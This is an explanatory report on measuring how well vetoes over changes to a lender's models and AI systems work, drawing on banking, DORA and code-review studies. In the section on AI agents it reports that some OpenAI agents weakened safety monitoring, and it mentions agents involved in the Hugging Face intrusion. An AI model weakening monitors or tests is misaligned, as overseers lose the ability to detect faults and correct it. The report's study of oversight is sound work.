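The lender's overloaded reviewer, who studies 50 changes a year and signs the rest unread, blocks 8.5 out of 100 on average and lets 6 harmful ones through. If the builders adopt AI tools and propose 200 changes, the reviewer still blocks 8.5 on average. The number of harmful changes that go live rises to 16, while the share of changes blocked halves to about 4%, a drop that looks like progress. At Spotify, AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of code changes accepted each month and led the company to review its quality controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

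The share of changes blocked also includes changes that were only delayed. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a gate at Meta that stopped risky code changes during code freezes, when the company limits what may go live. A developer whose change was blocked could make it safer or submit it unchanged after the freeze. The lender should therefore track each blocked change until staff release, revise or abandon it.

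The results of overrides matter more than their number. In the earlier example, two executives overrode blocks about equally often, but 29% of the changes released by the one who chose at random were harmful, compared with about 3% for the discerning one. A board could tell them apart within a year or so, because the chance that at most one of 15 released changes is harmful is only about 4% for the executive who chose at random and about 91% for the discerning one.

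Overrides should be judged by whether they did more good than harm. Comparing their failure rate with that of approved changes is unfair, because the reviewers had already picked out the overridden changes as doubtful. When all three reviewers have a veto, only about 0.1% of the changes they approve are harmful, so even the discerning executive looks reckless by comparison.

### Delays, waivers and failures

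*Streamlining change approval*, guidance from Google Cloud's software delivery research programme DORA, suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval from outside bodies. The lender should include changes that are still waiting. If the validator decides 10 changes within two days and leaves 5 open for two months, the average wait for decided changes is at most two days, even though a third of the changes are still undecided. Very short times are also worth checking, because five minutes isn't long enough to read an 80-page validation report.

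The board should see the total time since the first waiver, including renewals. The lender needs to define failure and set a waiting period beforehand, such as defaults within 12 months. Staff also watch overridden changes more closely than approved ones, so they will find a larger share of their faults. The lender could correct for this by examining a few approved changes just as closely.

### Changes that never ran

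A blocked change has no results, so the lender can't count how many blocks were mistaken. It can partly check this by giving the blocked version the same applications as the live model and recording its decisions without acting on them.

Suppose the two versions disagree about 80 of 1,000 applicants. The live model approves 40 whom the blocked version would refuse. The lender makes those loans, so it will eventually learn whether they are repaid. The live model refuses the other 40, whom the blocked version would approve, so the lender won't learn whether they would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them. That would be a limited live use of the blocked version, which needs the validator's agreement or an override.

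Parallel running also can't show how people react to a change. A blocked chatbot could answer copies of old questions, but no customer would read its flattery and act on it. Parallel running works best for faults that appear in the decisions themselves, such as a sudden rise in refusals for one group. The lender should randomly select which blocked changes to run, because the head of lending would pick the versions most likely to embarrass the validator.

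### How many records to read

If 5% of a large set of override records are defective, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains no defective ones is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 records this is 4.8%, so an auditor who reads that many has a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record. If only 1% are defective, the auditor must read 299 records for the same chance.

The lender's chief risk officer overrides perhaps 15 blocks a year, so the auditor should read all of those records. Sampling is more useful for output overrides. Loan officers made 400 in the earlier quarter, and because that set is fairly small, a sample of 55 would be enough. The auditor has to draw the records at random and check them against other evidence, such as the document that is supposed to prove an applicant's income, because a complete entry can still be false. If the auditor finds no defects, the true defect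 rate is probably below 5%, but it may not be zero.

The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who never objects. A reviewer whose true block rate is 5% would still approve 60 changes in a row about one time in 20, so a run of 60 approvals is compatible with any rate up to about 5%. The lender's single reviewer, who is expected to block 17% of changes, would approve 60 in a row only about once in 70,000 times. Such a run from that reviewer suggests that either the changes have become much better or the reviewer has stopped looking, and counting approvals can't distinguish the two.

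### Submitting a bad change on purpose

An auditor can test the veto by submitting a change with a known fault. For the lender, this could be a version of the scoring model that gives applicants a higher score for missing a payment. The deployment gate must refuse that exact version even if the reviewer approves it, so that a failed test does no harm.

One trial can't reliably distinguish a careful reviewer who catches 80% of harmful changes from the overloaded reviewer, who catches 40%. Over ten trials, the careful reviewer would have about an 88% chance of catching at least seven changes, and the overloaded one about a 5% chance. But ten trials a year would add a tenth to the reviewer's work, which is a lot for someone already short of time. The auditor also can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. And reviewers who lose pay over a missed test may start blocking anything unusual,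 so the lender should use the results to set workloads rather than bonuses.

Some of the planted changes should arrive under the head of lending's name, with a deadline. Approval can depend on who asks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined about 2,000 proposed code changes meant to make software run faster, roughly half from people and half from AI coding agents. In the project crewAI, maintainers accepted a deletion when a person proposed it, but the same deletion stalled at approval when it came from an automated account. The study doesn't establish why the approvers treated the two proposals differently, and they may have had a good reason to trust the person.

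The auditor should also compare the log with what is running on the servers, starting with the servers because a sample drawn from the log can't include a change that nobody logged. The auditor should trace each running version back to its approval to find changes that bypassed approval, then check whether any version allowed by an expired override is still running.

*Merged, Not Measured* offers a way to measure how often this happens. Of the human authors' changes that nobody else had approved, 61% went in anyway, usually because the author accepted them. Changes that went in without anyone else's approval made up about 29% of all human changes and about 8% of the agents' changes. Many software projects allow this, so these were not necessarily bypasses, though they would be at the lender.

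### A veto that halved loan defaults

The closest causal evidence about a veto comes from mortgage lending rather than changes to models. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers, whose pay depended on volume, could approve safer applications themselves, but riskier ones needed approval from a risk manager on a fixed salary.

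In May 2009 the bank extended this requirement to more applications, so loans could be compared before and after the change as well as on either side of the line. Among loans for 90% to 100% of a home's value, applicants with the bank's rating of 6 had defaulted 14.2% of the time, against 9.4% for those with the better rating of 5. After risk managers began reviewing the applicants rated 6, that group's default rate was 2.5%, lower than the 4.4% for applicants rated 5. Berg estimates that the risk managers' involvement reduced defaults by more than half.

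Loan officers could have altered an applicant's figures to avoid the review. To allow for this, Berg repeated the analysis using the first figures they entered. The effect was nearly as large, though Berg's slides from May 2014 show that it was statistically weaker.

The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed, but a board could not conclude from this figure alone that they were too lenient. Berg compares them to the devil's advocate, the church official who argues against making someone a saint. The church rarely rejects a candidate, because the prospect of opposition discourages weak proposals. The risk managers also had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which partly explains the rate.

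Rejections alone could explain the fall in the default rate, even if most of them were mistaken. Suppose 8 of 100 applicants would default and the risk manager rejects 20. To halve the default rate among the other 80, the rejected group must include about 5 of the 8 future defaulters. The other 15 or so would have repaid. Berg measured defaults but not the profit lost by rejecting people who would have repaid, so the study can't show whether the bank was better off overall. Faults in a scoring model are also harder to spot than a problem one risk manager cited when refusing a loan, an old house that obviously needed repairs.

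### Risk officers with and without power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk controls at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks with a high score in 2006 had a smaller share of bad loans in the financial crisis that followed. Between 2000 and 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's index went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its *tail risk*, measured by how badly its shares did on the stock market's worst days. The version published in 2013, which covers 1995 to 2010, also finds lower tail risk at banks with higher scores.

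The comparison follows each bank over time, so permanent differences between banks can't explain the result, but a change in culture might. A bank that becomes more cautious may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer more. Ellul and Yerramilli raise this possibility and use each bank's earlier history to try to rule it out. They didn't observe whether any risk officer could block a decision, and high pay is at best a sign of the officer's standing in the bank.

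A later, narrower study found that requiring banks to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer did not reduce their risk. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to comply with banks that already did, and also with banks just below the thresholds. One comparison gave weak evidence that a chief risk officer increased risk.

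The two results are compatible, because a bank that appoints a risk officer only to satisfy the law may give that person no power. But the later study had only 94 banks, few of which can have been near either threshold, and its estimates might not apply to the largest banks. The studies give some reason to think that a risk officer's standing within the bank matters more than the title, but they provide no direct evidence about vetoes over models.

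### What the DORA survey measured

The evidence against outside approval comes mainly from software teams. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, people whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failures. It recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early.

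The first result is partly true by definition, because performance includes how often and how quickly a team releases software, and waiting for a board slows releases. Failures may also lead to approval boards instead of the reverse, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. The survey can't establish which causes which, because everyone answered at one point in time and DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts.

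The finding about failures also rests on a coarse scale. People chose a range for the share of their changes that failed, and the lowest range was 0% to 15%. A reviewer would reduce the share of harmful changes among those the lender releases from 10% to 2.4%. The lender would give the same answer either way, so the survey could miss an improvement of that size.

DORA objects to distant reviewers who may not understand what they are approving, not to vetoes in general. This objection would apply more to an executive committee than to a validator who tests the model. DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from start to finish, and a colleague who must approve a change can also refuse it. DORA also found that people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group, so a published list of grounds and deadlines might help the lender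 more than another signature. In later research, DORA found that AI tools increase the amount of software teams deliver, but often reduce stability where the teams' foundations are weak (Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*).

### Changes made by AI agents

In the software projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the number of changes made by AI agents rose from 1,946 in January 2026 to 9,697 in June. In March, people reviewed 72% of the AI changes and 79% of other changes. A different weighting gives 77% and 76%, so it is unclear whether AI changes get less scrutiny.

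The type of change seems to matter more. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that accept some changes without review skipped it for 25% of agents' bug fixes but 69% of agents' changes to tests. For changes by people, the share was between 8% and 14% whatever the type. The study attributes this to projects saving their attention for changes that look risky. It measured visible traces of review, such as comments, which don't show how carefully anybody read the code.

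A weakened test can let later faults through, yet changes to tests look harmless because customers never see them. Changes made by AI are worth reviewing because, in October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring. The lender could require full approval whenever an agent alters a test, a monitor, the log or the gate.

Meta uses a risk score to decide which code changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify for the automated route. For changes by AI and other automated tools, the limit is the safest 20%, or 50% for certain approved procedures.

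If the lender had a score that good and could study only 10 of its 100 changes, those 10 would include 6 harmful ones instead of 1. But with about 10 harmful changes a year, the lender has too few past failures to build such a score. The 60% figure also describes only changes that a company already knows caused incidents, so it is weak evidence about faults that nobody traced.

### Why people leave a veto unused

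A reviewer who depends on the person under review has a reason to stay silent. In the Risk.net column *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, some senior model risk executives said they wonder whether their boards really care about model risk but would not dare to ask openly at work. Executives who won't ask that question may also hesitate to block a project the chief executive wants. Berg's risk managers had more protection. They earned a fixed salary, did not talk to borrowers and took the blame if too many loans defaulted, so they had less reason to approve a bad loan.

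Other reviewers lack staff. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had made two formal requests for delay, so it does use its authority, but its members are part-time. In the incident that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. Directors can't read that much themselves. The lender can measure this problem by counting the hours its validator has for each change that needs full approval.

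Fear of reprisal is harder to measure, because people leave no record of the objections they were afraid to make. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

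The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

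The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI legitimately needs to protect sensitive information, particularly about security, and an employer often can't publish investigation details. But OpenAI has not identified the information or explained what the researchers did wrong with it. The researchers have their own reputations to defend. It is also possible that they broke a policy and that OpenAI would have been more forgiving if their work had been less inconvenient.

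Chan doesn't report that any of the three had blocked a release, so this was not a dispute over a veto. It could still affect how people use one, because colleagues who can't tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or an objection may decide that both are dangerous, even if the company's account is accurate.

The lender can reduce that uncertainty by writing down, before any dispute, what its validator may share with an outside evaluator and who can approve sharing anything else. If it later wants to dismiss the validator, the board could have an outside investigator examine the case before it consents. Internal audit should also check whether reviewers stop blocking changes afterwards. A reviewer who normally blocks 17% of changes would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of blocking none in a quarter with 25 changes. Such a quarter would justify asking the reviewers, in confidence, what they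 had decided not to raise.
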